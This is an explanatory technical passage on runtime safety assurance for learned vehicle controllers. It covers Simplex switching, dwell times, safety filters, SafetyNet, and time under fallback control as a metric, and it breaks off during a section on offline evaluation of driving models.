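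Switching between controllers can make a car unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose each controller halves the car's lateral error every two seconds, but a switch can first triple it. If the controllers swap every second, the error can grow by a factor of 3 × 0.71, or about 2.1, with each switch. If each one keeps control for more than 3.2 seconds, the error shrinks from one switch to the next.

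This minimum period is called the dwell time. In a Simplex design it applies only to the fallback, because the switch must be able to remove the learned controller at any moment.

A safety margin can do a similar job. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. Its fallback controller brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop the rover at least 20 cm from any obstacle. Braking from full speed takes 20 cm, and the researchers add 1 cm for the gaps between sensors, so the fallback has to take over before the nearest obstacle is within 41 cm. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The extra 40 cm is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, so the fallback cannot be needed again immediately.

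### A delivery robot with a dwell time of 12.45 seconds

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2025) shows how much of a drawback a long dwell time can be. The delivery robot in the study has a top speed of 1 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its path. The learned controller used reinforcement learning with a behaviour-cloning component, trained on recorded driving by three conventional controllers. The fallback steers toward a point 1 m ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

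To find out where the fallback could be trusted, the team simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They counted the robot as settled once it had stayed within 10 cm of the path for 1.5 seconds. Within the region where it always settled, it never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. They shrank this region by 5 cm, the furthest the robot can move in one control period, and set the switch to trigger at the edge of the smaller region. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they used this as the dwell time.

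They then simulated each controller 30 times on a track with square corners. To provoke failures, they also included a controller whose training they had stopped early.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained, in Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained, alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained, in Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
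| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit, which neither managed alone. But the robot was then about as slow as under the fallback alone and strayed further from the path, so using the fallback all the time would have been better on this track. The dwell time of 12.45 seconds probably explains the low speed. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers 6.2 m in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 m or 10 m long, so an intervention at one corner would last most of the way to the next.

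On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller hardly needed the fallback. In Simplex, it averaged 0.543 m/s, compared with 0.498 m/s for the fallback alone, and followed the path slightly more closely.

The results also show a gap in the safety argument. According to the analysis, the robot should never have strayed more than 0.681 m, but it reached 0.936 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners of the simple square track, which the random paths in their million simulations of the fallback had not covered. The team also ran the design on a physical robot, but documented this only with a video.

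### Neural Simplex: returning control and retraining

Phan and colleagues also propose a less cautious rule for returning control to the network. The switch simulates the network's next several steps and hands back control if none of them would trigger the fallback. The rule is better suited to controllers that work from positions and speeds than to camera-based networks, whose later commands are hard to predict.

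Returning control to the network makes more sense if it has learned to avoid the mistake that triggered the fallback. While the fallback drives, the network continues to output commands, but the car does not execute them. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and retraining heavily penalizes those that would have led to an unrecoverable situation. The fallback's commands are never used as training examples, because the network might then learn to drive like the fallback and lose its advantage over it.

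A pendulum experiment suggests that the penalties are essential. The researchers trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one and training on the replacement. These networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for such commands produced none. A safety mechanism that corrects a network's commands during training without penalising them can therefore leave the network dependent on the correction.

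In the rover simulation, the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then ran the network from 1,000 starting points without a fallback. Retraining increased the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970 and reduced the number that would have triggered the fallback from 100 to 8. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may be specific to that layout.

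### Black-box Simplex: checking each plan instead of the fallback

Verifying a fallback is hard when the vehicle is complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plans during driving. At every step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as at rest by the side of the road.
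3. A checker simulates the whole plan. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout and remain safe afterwards, the checker stores the plan and the vehicle carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

The proof of safety is that the vehicle starts with a stored safe plan and only another safe plan can replace it, so it always has a safe plan to follow. The proof holds even if the learned controller and the fallback are both wrong.

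Suppose a car at 20 m/s has a stored plan to brake at 8 m/s², which takes 25 commands at ten steps a second. If the next three proposals fail the check, the car carries out three braking commands and slows to 17.6 m/s. If the fourth passes, the learned controller resumes control. This avoids a long dwell time, but the theorem does not address comfort, and a controller whose plans pass only occasionally would make the car brake in bursts.

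The proof of safety now depends on the checker and the model it uses. Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the design in simulations of robots and of F-16 aircraft, where 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. On a public road, a plan's safety depends on accurate predictions of what other drivers will do, because they do not share their plans with the car.

### Blending two controllers on a model car

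A sudden switch between controllers can jolt passengers, so Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, mix the two controllers' commands. They tested this on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale car. Its learned controller was a version of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network that also received the car's speed. The other controller found the lane lines with conventional image processing and steered full left (−30°), straight ahead (0°) or full right (30°).

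The steering command was a weighted average of the network's steering angle and the lane detector's. A reinforcement-learning program set the weights and the speed, with a reward for driving fast near the middle of the track. The network's weight was typically 0.95 on straight sections and 0.80 in bends. In a bend where the network's angle was 20° to the right and the lane detector's was 30° to the right, the car would steer 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 30 = 22° to the right.

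At an average speed of about 0.4 m/s, the car left the track 60% fewer times with blending than with the network alone. At 0.65 m/s, it left the track three times in ten laps with the blended controller. In an earlier test at that speed, it had left the track eight times with the network and ten times with the lane detector, counting only the bends.

The second controller became unreliable above 0.35 m/s, so it was not a trustworthy fallback. The researchers say the method suits only limits that a system may occasionally break, and the results support blending as a way to improve driving rather than as a safety guarantee. Blending also took longer to compute, averaging 130 milliseconds per command instead of about 80. A road car at 20 m/s would travel about a metre in the extra 50 milliseconds or so.

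Blending can also create a hazard that neither controller would cause. If one controller steers 2° left around an obstacle and the other steers 2° right, an equal mix sends the car straight into it. A conventional Simplex switch cannot create this hazard because it always carries out one controller's command unchanged.

### SafetyNet: a fallback layer for city driving

The experiments above had little or no traffic. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe Simplex-Drive, which combines a learned controller with a fallback that avoids velocities leading to a collision. They proved the design correct and found it safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic.

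A fuller example, with tests on public roads, is *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from Toyota's self-driving division. Its planner learned by imitation from 300 hours of human driving. It receives a map, a route and the detected positions of other road users, and outputs a trajectory. A rule-based layer then checks three things:

- **Feasibility**: whether acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering changes stay within the car's limits.
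- **Legality**: whether the car would run a red light or stop sign, ignore another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision risk**: whether the car would touch an obstacle or the predicted position of another road user, or come too close to one.

If the trajectory passes the checks, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on them and picks the one closest to the learned trajectory.

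The team tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded city driving that the planner had not trained on.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving much more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The remaining rate is one collision every 217 miles, under a strict definition that includes passing within 5 cm of an object. The layer kept collisions low even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which had many more collisions without it. A low collision rate for the complete system is therefore weak evidence of how well its planner drives.

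The most common reasons for intervening were trajectories that went off the drivable surface, touched another road user's predicted position, left too small a gap, required an infeasible steering change or hit a fixed object. Several of these are steering problems. The planner took corners too tightly, and it seemed to treat all vehicles as similar in size, so it could steer into the side of a bus.

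Near traffic lights, the planner sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. Vitelli and colleagues trace this to the artificially displaced examples used to teach it to recover, which are the standard remedy for another weakness of imitation learning.

The layer missed some failures because it set no minimum distance from the lane boundary and did not fully allow for errors in its predictions. In one simulated case, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each trajectory had passed the checks, but the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. In Simplex terms, the layer did not check whether each trajectory left the fallback enough room.

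The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars, and the fallback controlled it for about 7.9% of the driving time. The collision rate from simulation implies about 0.7 collisions over that distance, so the road test was too short to test that rate.

### Arbitration in production cars

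Some production software now combines a learned driving system with a conventional one. On its product page for DRIVE AV, NVIDIA describes a "dual-stack architecture". One stack uses safety-certified software for perception and planning, and the other is an end-to-end AI system that runs Alpamayo, a model that reasons about the scene before it plans. NVIDIA names the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car with DRIVE AV, in a driver-assistance version.

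At an industry event in Japan in September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun said that each stack produces its own trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). NVIDIA compresses the largest version of Alpamayo from 34 billion parameters to about two billion for use in cars. At the same event, a PwC consultant said that most developers now combine rules for safety limits with an end-to-end model for judging situations.

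The event report doesn't give the rule NVIDIA's layer uses to choose between trajectories, and the safety argument depends on that rule. If the car follows the learned trajectory only when the classical stack can still recover from it, the design is a form of Simplex. If the layer picks the trajectory with the better score, a scoring error can make it choose a dangerous one even when the other is safe. Both stacks could also make the same mistake if they rely on the same cameras.

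### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safety filter changes a command only as much as is needed to keep the car in a safe set of states. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its first priority is to enforce the safety limits, and its second is to keep the output as close as possible to the main controller's command. Unlike a switch, a filter can correct the steering slightly and leave the rest of the command unchanged.

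The usual tool is a barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For lane keeping, it can be the distance d between the side of the car and the lane boundary. Let v be the speed at which the car drifts toward the boundary. A simple rule is that the drift may never exceed a fixed multiple of the remaining distance:

v ≤ k₁ × d

With a gain k₁ of 1 per second, a car 0.4 m from the boundary may drift toward it at up to 0.4 m/s. The permitted drift speed falls toward zero as the car gets closer, so the car never reaches the boundary.

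Steering cannot change the drift instantly, because it acts through sideways acceleration. The filter therefore also limits how fast the car may use up its remaining margin, k₁ × d − v. The margin may shrink by at most k₂ times its current value per second. If a is the acceleration back toward the centre of the lane, the two rules together give

a ≥ (k₁ + k₂) × v − k₁ × k₂ × d

Suppose the car is 0.4 m from the boundary and drifts toward it at 0.3 m/s, with both gains equal to 1 per second. The filter then demands

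a ≥ 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 m/s²

At 20 m/s on a straight road, this takes only 0.08° of steering. If the network's steering command already produces an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² toward the centre, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the command would keep the wheels straight, the filter adds the 0.08°.

The opposite boundary sets an upper limit. In a 3.5 m lane, a car 1.9 m wide has 1.2 m of room on that side, and the same rule gives a maximum of 1.8 m/s². The filter passes any command between 0.2 and 1.8 m/s² and changes any other command to the nearer limit.

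The filter keeps the car in the lane but does not return it to the centre. If the network keeps steering outward and the filter applies only the minimum correction, the car will be 18 cm from the boundary after one second and 8 cm after two. A Simplex fallback would steer the car back to the centre. Engineers who want more room can measure d from a line inside the lane marking.

The gains determine how early the filter acts. With 3 m/s² available, a drift of 0.3 m/s can be stopped within 1.5 cm, so a filter that intervenes at 40 cm is very cautious. With both gains at 2 per second, it would not intervene yet. Higher gains delay the correction further and can make it too large. For a car that is 0.3 m from the boundary and drifting at 1.05 m/s, gains of 4 per second satisfy the first rule but require 3.6 m/s², which is above the 3 m/s² limit for lane keeping. The car could still stay within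 the boundary, since stopping the drift at 3 m/s² takes only 18 cm, but no permitted command satisfies the filter's condition. Engineers must choose the gains and the barrier function so that this cannot happen.

The filter's guarantee also depends on its inputs. On a bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s, the car needs 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow the road. If it has drifted toward the outside of the bend, the filter must require 2.2 m/s² in total. A filter without the road's curvature as an input would allow 0.2 m/s², and the car would run out of its lane. An error in the lane estimate also makes the filter's requirement wrong.

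Wei Xiao and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a safety filter based on barrier functions on a full-size car in 2022. They built the filter into a camera-based driving network as a layer, so that training could adjust the network and the filter's gains together. The car followed its lane and avoided parked vehicles, some real and some added to its camera images. The filter still depended on distances estimated from those images.

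### Whether stopping is safe

Many fallbacks end by bringing the vehicle to a stop. The rover in the neural Simplex study brakes, SafetyNet can trigger an emergency stop, and Mehmood and colleagues treat a vehicle as permanently safe while it remains at rest, provided it could stop safely. An F-16 cannot stop in midair, so its automatic collision-avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how this system saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in 2016.

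For a car, stopping is not always safe either. Two crashes in October 2025 show what can happen to a car that is stationary in a traffic lane:

- **Florida, 6 October**: a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9:25 p.m. A lorry tried to avoid it but clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver died, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*.
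- **Arizona, 31 October**: a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa just after 3 a.m., and the Tesla's driver died. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with the US road safety regulator.

Electrek matched the Florida crash in the same way. In both reports, Tesla listed the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The company blacked out the description of each crash and the software version (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The public records do not show why either car stopped, or whether the system or the driver stopped it, so they are not evidence that a fallback failed. They do show that a stationary car is not necessarily in a safe state, because drivers behind it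 may not notice it in time.

A stationary car can be hit from behind if approaching drivers cannot see it from far enough away. A lorry travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) needs about 142 m to stop if its driver takes two seconds to react and it brakes at 5 m/s², so the driver has to recognise from that distance that the car ahead is not moving. A safe set that includes every stationary state does not account for this risk.

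A safer fallback would pull over before stopping, but this is much harder. With sideways acceleration limited to 1 m/s², moving across one lane 3.5 m wide takes at least 3.7 seconds. Crossing two lane widths to reach the shoulder takes at least 5.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 106 m. Throughout the maneuver, the fallback needs the positions of the lanes and of any traffic beside and behind the car. If it took over because perception had failed, it may not have this information.

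Even a stop within the lane requires steering. Suppose the fallback brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s just as the car enters the 200 m bend, and keeps the wheels straight. The car needs 25 m to stop, but it touches the lane line after 18 m and stops about 0.8 m over it. The fallback therefore needs a lane estimate that still works, or at least a recent plan of the road ahead that it can follow while it brakes.

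## Time under fallback control as a measure

In SafetyNet's road test, the fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the time. The figure would be 0% for a car without a monitor, because nothing would take control away from the network, so a low figure does not by itself show that the learned planner drives well.

### The formula and its relatives

time under fallback control = time during which the fallback steers / total driving time

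If the fallback takes over n times in a drive of T seconds, for an average of d seconds each time, the measure equals n × d / T. Some studies report the share of time the learned controller is in control, which is 1 − n × d / T.

Several related figures are easy to confuse with it:

- **Intervention rate**: the number of takeovers per hour or per kilometre, however long each one lasts.
- **Distance between interventions**: the distance driven divided by the number of takeovers.
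- **Share of actions judged safe**: the share of the learned controller's commands that the monitor accepts.

Suppose two cars each drive for an hour at 20 m/s, covering 72 km. In the first car, the fallback intervenes 60 times for 2 seconds each, and in the second, it intervenes 3 times for 40 seconds each. Both cars spend 120 seconds, or 3.3% of the hour, under fallback control, but the first averages one intervention every 1.2 km and the second one every 24 km.

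The share of time a system is in control also differs from the share of distance. Goff and colleagues collected about two months of data from 500 openpilot users, whose cars used a learned policy for steering and conventional cruise control for speed. One of the two policies they tested was engaged for 27.6% of the time but 48.1% of the distance. These figures imply that the cars' average speed was about 2.4 times as high with the system on as with it off, presumably because people used it mostly on faster roads.

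### NVIDIA's autonomy score

Bojarski and colleagues scored their 2016 steering network by its "autonomy", which is the learned controller's share of control when a human is the fallback. Their simulator had no human in it, so they counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, and put the car back in the right place. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to retake control, re-centre the car and switch the self-steering back on:

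autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100%

Ten interventions in a 600-second drive, counted as six seconds each, total 60 seconds, so the score is 90%. If each one counted as 12 seconds, the same drive would score 80%.

The score also depends on the one-metre threshold. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane touches the line when it is 0.8 m off centre, so the simulated human would intervene only after the car had crossed the line by 20 cm. A network that wandered up to 0.9 m to either side for the whole drive would score 100%.

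The team ran the simulator on about three hours of recorded routes, but the paper gives no overall score for them. The figure of about 98% for a typical local drive comes from road tests, in which the team measured the share of time the car steered itself. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes.

The car also drove 10 miles on a motorway, the Garden State Parkway, without intervention, which would take ten minutes at 60 mph. If takeovers happened once every five minutes on average, a ten-minute drive would have about a 14% chance of passing without one, so this drive is only weak evidence that the network did better on the motorway.

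### Four learned controllers on a model car

The fullest comparison of this measure between simulation and a physical vehicle comes from Musau and colleagues, whose reachability monitor checked each steering command one second ahead. They trained four steering controllers in simulation, all on a track without obstacles and for a speed of 1.0 m/s:

- **Camera network**: a version of NVIDIA's 2016 network, trained to copy a program that kept the car in the middle of the track.
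- **Lidar cloning**: a much smaller network trained in the same way, with nine distance readings as its input.
- **Soft Actor-Critic**: a network of the same size as the lidar-cloning one, trained by reinforcement learning to get round the track quickly.
- **Augmented Random Search**: another reinforcement-learning method, which here produced a single table of weights for 271 distance readings.

When the monitor rejected a command, a simple program that steers toward open gaps took over. It kept control until the learned controller had proposed 25 safe commands in a row, which took at least 1.25 seconds.

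In simulation, the team ran 1,440 episodes of up to a minute, at three speeds, with either no traffic cones or six placed at random. They then ran the one-tenth-scale car 80 times on a laboratory track without cones, at the two lower speeds. The table shows the average percentage of time that each learned controller was in control on a track without cones. The figures for the physical car are from runs in which the monitor had 25 milliseconds per check.

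| Controller | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Physical, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1.0 m/s | Physical, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 94.1% | 12.4% | 78.6% | 10.0% |
| Lidar cloning | 99.3% | 24.3% | 94.8% | 14.4% |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 50.3% | 26.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Augmented Random Search | 69.0% | 21.2% | 50.0% | 23.6% |

At 1.0 m/s, the lidar-cloning network steered nearly all the time in simulation but only a seventh of the time on the real car. Soft Actor-Critic's steering time hardly fell, because its aggressive cornering had set off the monitor so often in simulation that it was already steering very little there. Its small drop therefore doesn't mean it coped better with the real car.

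The simulated car crashed in 93 of the 1,440 runs, and the physical car never crashed. Of those crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation-learned controllers. At that speed on the empty track, these two were in control for 53% and 44% of the time, compared with 9% for Soft Actor-Critic. So the controllers that the monitor left in control for longer at this speed also had most of the crashes.

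The clean record on the physical track is weak evidence about the learned controllers. Averaged over all 80 runs, they steered about 17% of the time, and the gap-following program steered the rest. If each run lasted a minute, as in simulation, the four controllers together steered for roughly 13 minutes. The physical tests also left out the cones and the top speed, which had made the simulated runs harder.

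### Why the physical figures fell so far

Musau and colleagues name the size of the track as the main reason the table shows worse results on the physical car than in simulation. The simulated track was 2 m wide at its narrowest point, while most of the physical track was less than 1 m wide. They think the move from simulation to a real car also played a part, since real sensors are noisier and the real car handles differently.

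The monitor's assumption of a fixed steering angle causes more false alarms when the walls are close. A car 0.3 m wide, driving at 1.0 m/s along the middle of a track 2 m wide, can't reach a wall within a second even at its full steering angle of 34°. On a track 0.9 m wide, it can reach one in that time at 16°, so an ordinary steering command in a bend can set off the monitor.

The rule for handing control back magnifies the effect. The learned controller steers only if its last 25 commands were all judged safe. If the monitor rejected a fraction p of commands at random, the learned controller's share of control would be

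(1 − p)²⁵

If the monitor rejects 1% of commands, the network's share of control is 78%. If it rejects 9%, the share is 9%. This drop is close to the one measured for the camera network at 1.0 m/s. Real rejections cluster in bends, so the formula can't be used to work out how many commands the monitor rejected in the experiment. But it shows that the network's share of control can fall sharply after only a modest change in the share of safe actions.

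The vehicle model also had different parameters for the physical car, and the learned controllers ran on a separate computer because the camera network needed too much of the car's processing power. Running the controllers on a simulated copy of the narrow track would have separated the effect of its width from the effects of the other changes, but Musau and colleagues did not do this.

The controllers' ranking may not be more reliable than their percentages of time under fallback control, even though all four faced the same walls. At 1.0 m/s, the order in simulation was lidar cloning, camera network, Augmented Random Search and Soft Actor-Critic, but on the physical car Augmented Random Search rose from third to first. At 0.5 m/s, Soft Actor-Critic rose from last in simulation to first on the physical car. Each physical average comes from five runs, and individual runs typically differed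 from their average by 3 to 8 percentage points, so most of these changes in rank could be due to chance.

The camera network's drop in rank is more consistent. At both speeds, it was second in simulation and either last or within 0.2 points of last on the physical car, including in the runs where the monitor had only 10 milliseconds. This fits the idea that a network trained on simulated pictures loses more performance when moved to a real laboratory than one that receives distances, but a narrow track could also put this network's way of steering at a disadvantage.

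### Safe actions and collisions

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, extended the work to simulated races against other cars. They tested a camera network, a conventional path follower and a gap follower, each with and without the fallback. Every combination of speed, traffic and obstacles had five one-minute runs, so there were 60 runs per controller in each condition. Adding up the published collision frequencies gives these totals:

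| Controller | Runs with a collision, no fallback | Runs with a collision, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The fallback helped a great deal overall, but the share of actions judged safe was a poor predictor of crashes. At 0.5 m/s with obstacles, in the lighter of two levels of traffic, the path follower crashed in all five runs without the fallback, even though the monitor judged 96.6% of its actions safe. The remaining 3.4% of a one-minute run is about two seconds, which is long enough to hit a cone. With the fallback, the monitor judged 94.0% of actions safe and there were no crashes.

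The gap follower had the opposite problem. It heads for the widest opening, which often takes it close to walls and other cars. At 1.0 m/s in the heavier traffic with obstacles, the monitor accepted only 63.6% of its actions, but the gap follower never crashed.

At 0.5 m/s in the lighter traffic, the gap follower had no collisions on its own but, oddly, crashed in every run with the fallback added, both with and without obstacles. The share of its actions judged safe fell from about 88% to about 18%. All ten of its collisions with the fallback came from this setting.

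The paper does not explain why. The fallback was a cautious gap follower, limited to 0.3 m/s, and it stopped completely when an obstacle came within half a metre. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so the fallback may have turned a car that had been keeping pace with the traffic into an obstacle. But the same fallback caused no crashes when the gap follower's normal speed was 1.0 or 1.5 m/s, so its low speed can't be the whole explanation. The safe share varied very little between the five runs, so they may all have repeated much the same crash. Whatever caused the crashes, more time under fallback control was more dangerous here, because nobody had verified that the fallback was safe.

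A longer prediction horizon removed the remaining collisions in later experiments. It also made the fallback take over much more often, although Musau and colleagues give no figures for the increase. A car that spends more time under fallback control can therefore be safer, so this measure alone can't show which version of a car is safer.

### One number with several causes

The extended study also varied how much error the monitor allowed for in its model of the car, while keeping the same camera network. When the monitor allowed for no error, and the car estimated its own position from its sensors, the network was in control 77.3% of the time. This fell to 57.6% when the monitor allowed for errors of 20% in the model's parameters. With a 45% allowance, the network was in control 1.6% of the time, because the predicted region had become so large that it nearly always touched something.

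That drop of about 76 percentage points involves no change in how well the network steers, yet it is nearly as large as the biggest drop in the move from simulation to the physical car, which was 82 points. The table lists it beside comparisons from the first study, all made in simulation.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Learned controller's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar cloning replaced by Soft Actor-Critic | 1.0 m/s, no cones | 94.8% → 11.1% |
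| Six cones added | Camera network, 1.0 m/s | 78.6% → 54.0% |
| Speed raised from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | Camera network, no cones | 94.1% → 53.1% |
| Allowance for model error raised from 0% to 45% | Camera network | 77.3% → 1.6% |

The share of time under fallback control depends on how good the controller is, how difficult the setting is and how readily the monitor triggers the fallback. The final percentage alone does not show how much each factor contributed.

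Time under fallback control also depends on the rule for returning control to the learned controller. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested in 2025 stayed under fallback control for at least 12.45 seconds after every intervention, ten times the minimum in the first model-car study. They suggest requiring only an average dwell time, which would let the learned controller return sooner but would need stricter monitoring of each handover. This change would reduce the time under fallback control without altering the learned controller.

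A more cautious monitor can reduce the time under fallback control. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) drove a physical robot in circles and injected steering faults. On the gentlest circle, with the slower of their two fallback controllers, they compared a monitor that looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead with one that looked 15 periods ahead. With the shorter horizon, the fallback took over six times for an average of 12.0 seconds, and the robot strayed up to 6.4 m from its path. With the longer horizon, it took over seven times for an average of 2.2 seconds, and the robot strayed at most 0.57 m.

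That is about 72 seconds of fallback control compared with 15 seconds. The faults were real, so catching them early left the robot with less to recover from. On the narrow model-car track, many alarms were probably false, so more caution would mostly have added needless interventions.

### When the fallback is a person

Human drivers take over for many reasons, and most may have nothing to do with steering. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) sorts 308 occasions on which drivers switched off their assistance system. Braking led to 209 of them, and steering without pedal input led to 18, or 6%. The study selected moments when the car was closing in on the one ahead, so braking was bound to be the most common cause, and the 6% can't be applied to driving in general. But the example shows that a total count of takeovers may be a poor measure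 of lateral control.

Even a careful road test can provide no evidence about learned steering. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a partly learned planner over more than 500 miles in and around Las Vegas. The planner chose only the car's speed along the lane centre and left sideways corrections to other software, so a takeover rate from such a test is evidence only about following traffic.

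What counts as an intervention may also have to change when the system learns from its driver. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of each drive during which the driver is overriding the system, and reports it separately for the pedals and the set speed. The learning version stores the driver's changes to the set speed and applies them on the next drive. For that version, the study counts only new changes, because changes the driver had already asked for would otherwise raise its intervention rate.

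Drivers also choose when to switch a system on. Goff and colleagues' two openpilot policies were engaged for 27.6% and 29.9% of the time. With the first, people drove for the other 72.4%, but much of that was probably on streets where they never intended to use the system. The trips differed between the two policies, so the 2.3-point gap could come from the roads or the drivers as easily as from the steering.

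### What to report beside it

A figure for time under fallback control becomes informative when a study also gives:

1. the number of interventions and how long they lasted
2. the collisions, departures from the safe set and largest deviation from the path, with a note of which controller was steering at the time
3. the monitor's horizon, its allowance for error and the rule for returning control
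4. the speed, the width of the road or track, and the obstacles
5. results for the learned controller alone, where that is safe to test, and for the fallback alone
6. the result for a trusted controller under the same monitor
7. the variation between runs

The sixth item would have helped most with the model-car results. Two of the learned controllers in the first study copied a path-tracking program. If that program had also been in control for only 10% or 15% of the time on the narrow track, the track and the monitor would explain most of the drop, but if it had kept control for 80% of the time, the drop would be mainly due to the copies.

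The 2026 robot study comes closer to this standard than most. For each horizon and each circle, Jäger and colleagues list the number of interventions, their average length, the number of safety violations and the largest deviation. These figures show that with both fallback controllers available and a horizon of ten periods, the robot broke its 1 m limit three times, even though the same horizon had been sufficient with either fallback alone.

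They then let a behaviour-cloned network drive the robot along an urban test route, with a horizon of 12 periods. Over three runs, the fallback intervened three times, for at most 1.05 seconds at a time, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. They left out the interventions at the start and end of the route, which they attribute to jumps in the planned path. They do not report how the network would have done without the fallback or how long the runs took. Three seconds of fallback control would be 5% of a one-minute run but 0.5% of a ten-minute one.

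## Why a low error on recorded driving does not show that a car drives well

Measuring how long a car spends under fallback control requires driving a real or simulated car. A test on recorded driving doesn't, so researchers run it first and most often.

An offline test only compares the network's outputs with recorded human driving, whereas in a closed-loop test the outputs control a real or simulated car.

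The usual offline measures for networks that output a steering angle are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error. For networks that output a path, the usual measure is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the planned waypoints and the human driver's positions at the same times.

A low error on recorded driving does not reliably show that a network will drive well, or even that it will drive better than a network with a higher error, although people use it to infer both.

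### Constant and alternating errors

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a straight road, and its network steers 0.1° too far left in every frame. The lateral acceleration is

25² × 0.00175 / 2.8 = 0.39 m/s²

If nothing corrects the error, the car moves 0.78 m sideways in two seconds. A 1.9 m wide car that started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane would then be almost at the lane line.

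A second network's error alternates between 0.1° to the left and 0.1° to the right with each frame, at ten frames a second. Each error to the right cancels the heading change from the error before it, so after two seconds the car has drifted only 4 cm sideways. Both networks have a mean absolute error of 0.1° and the same mean squared error.

A third network is exactly right in 980 frames out of 1,000. In the other 20, it keeps the wheels straight on a bend of 200 m radius, which needs a wheel angle of 0.8°. Its mean absolute error is 0.016°, about a sixth of the other two networks', but its car leaves the lane 0.7 seconds into the bend.

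The constant error is dangerous only if the network doesn't correct the car's drift. If the network also steers back by 1° for each metre the car is off centre, and corrects its heading too, the car settles 10 cm left of the middle. Whether the same offline error is harmless therefore depends on how the network steers when the car is out of position, which ordinary recordings hardly test.

### The 2018 study of 45 driving models

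Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a network's error on recorded driving predicts how well it drives. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks differed in depth, loss function and training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. Each network predicted only the steering angle. The demonstrator, a program with access to the full map, controlled the throttle and brake, so the study mostly tests steering.

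The team scored the networks on recordings at several stages of training, and also had them drive 25 trips in a town and weather they had not trained on. The table shows the absolute correlation between each offline measure and the share of trips completed.

| Offline measure | Recordings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
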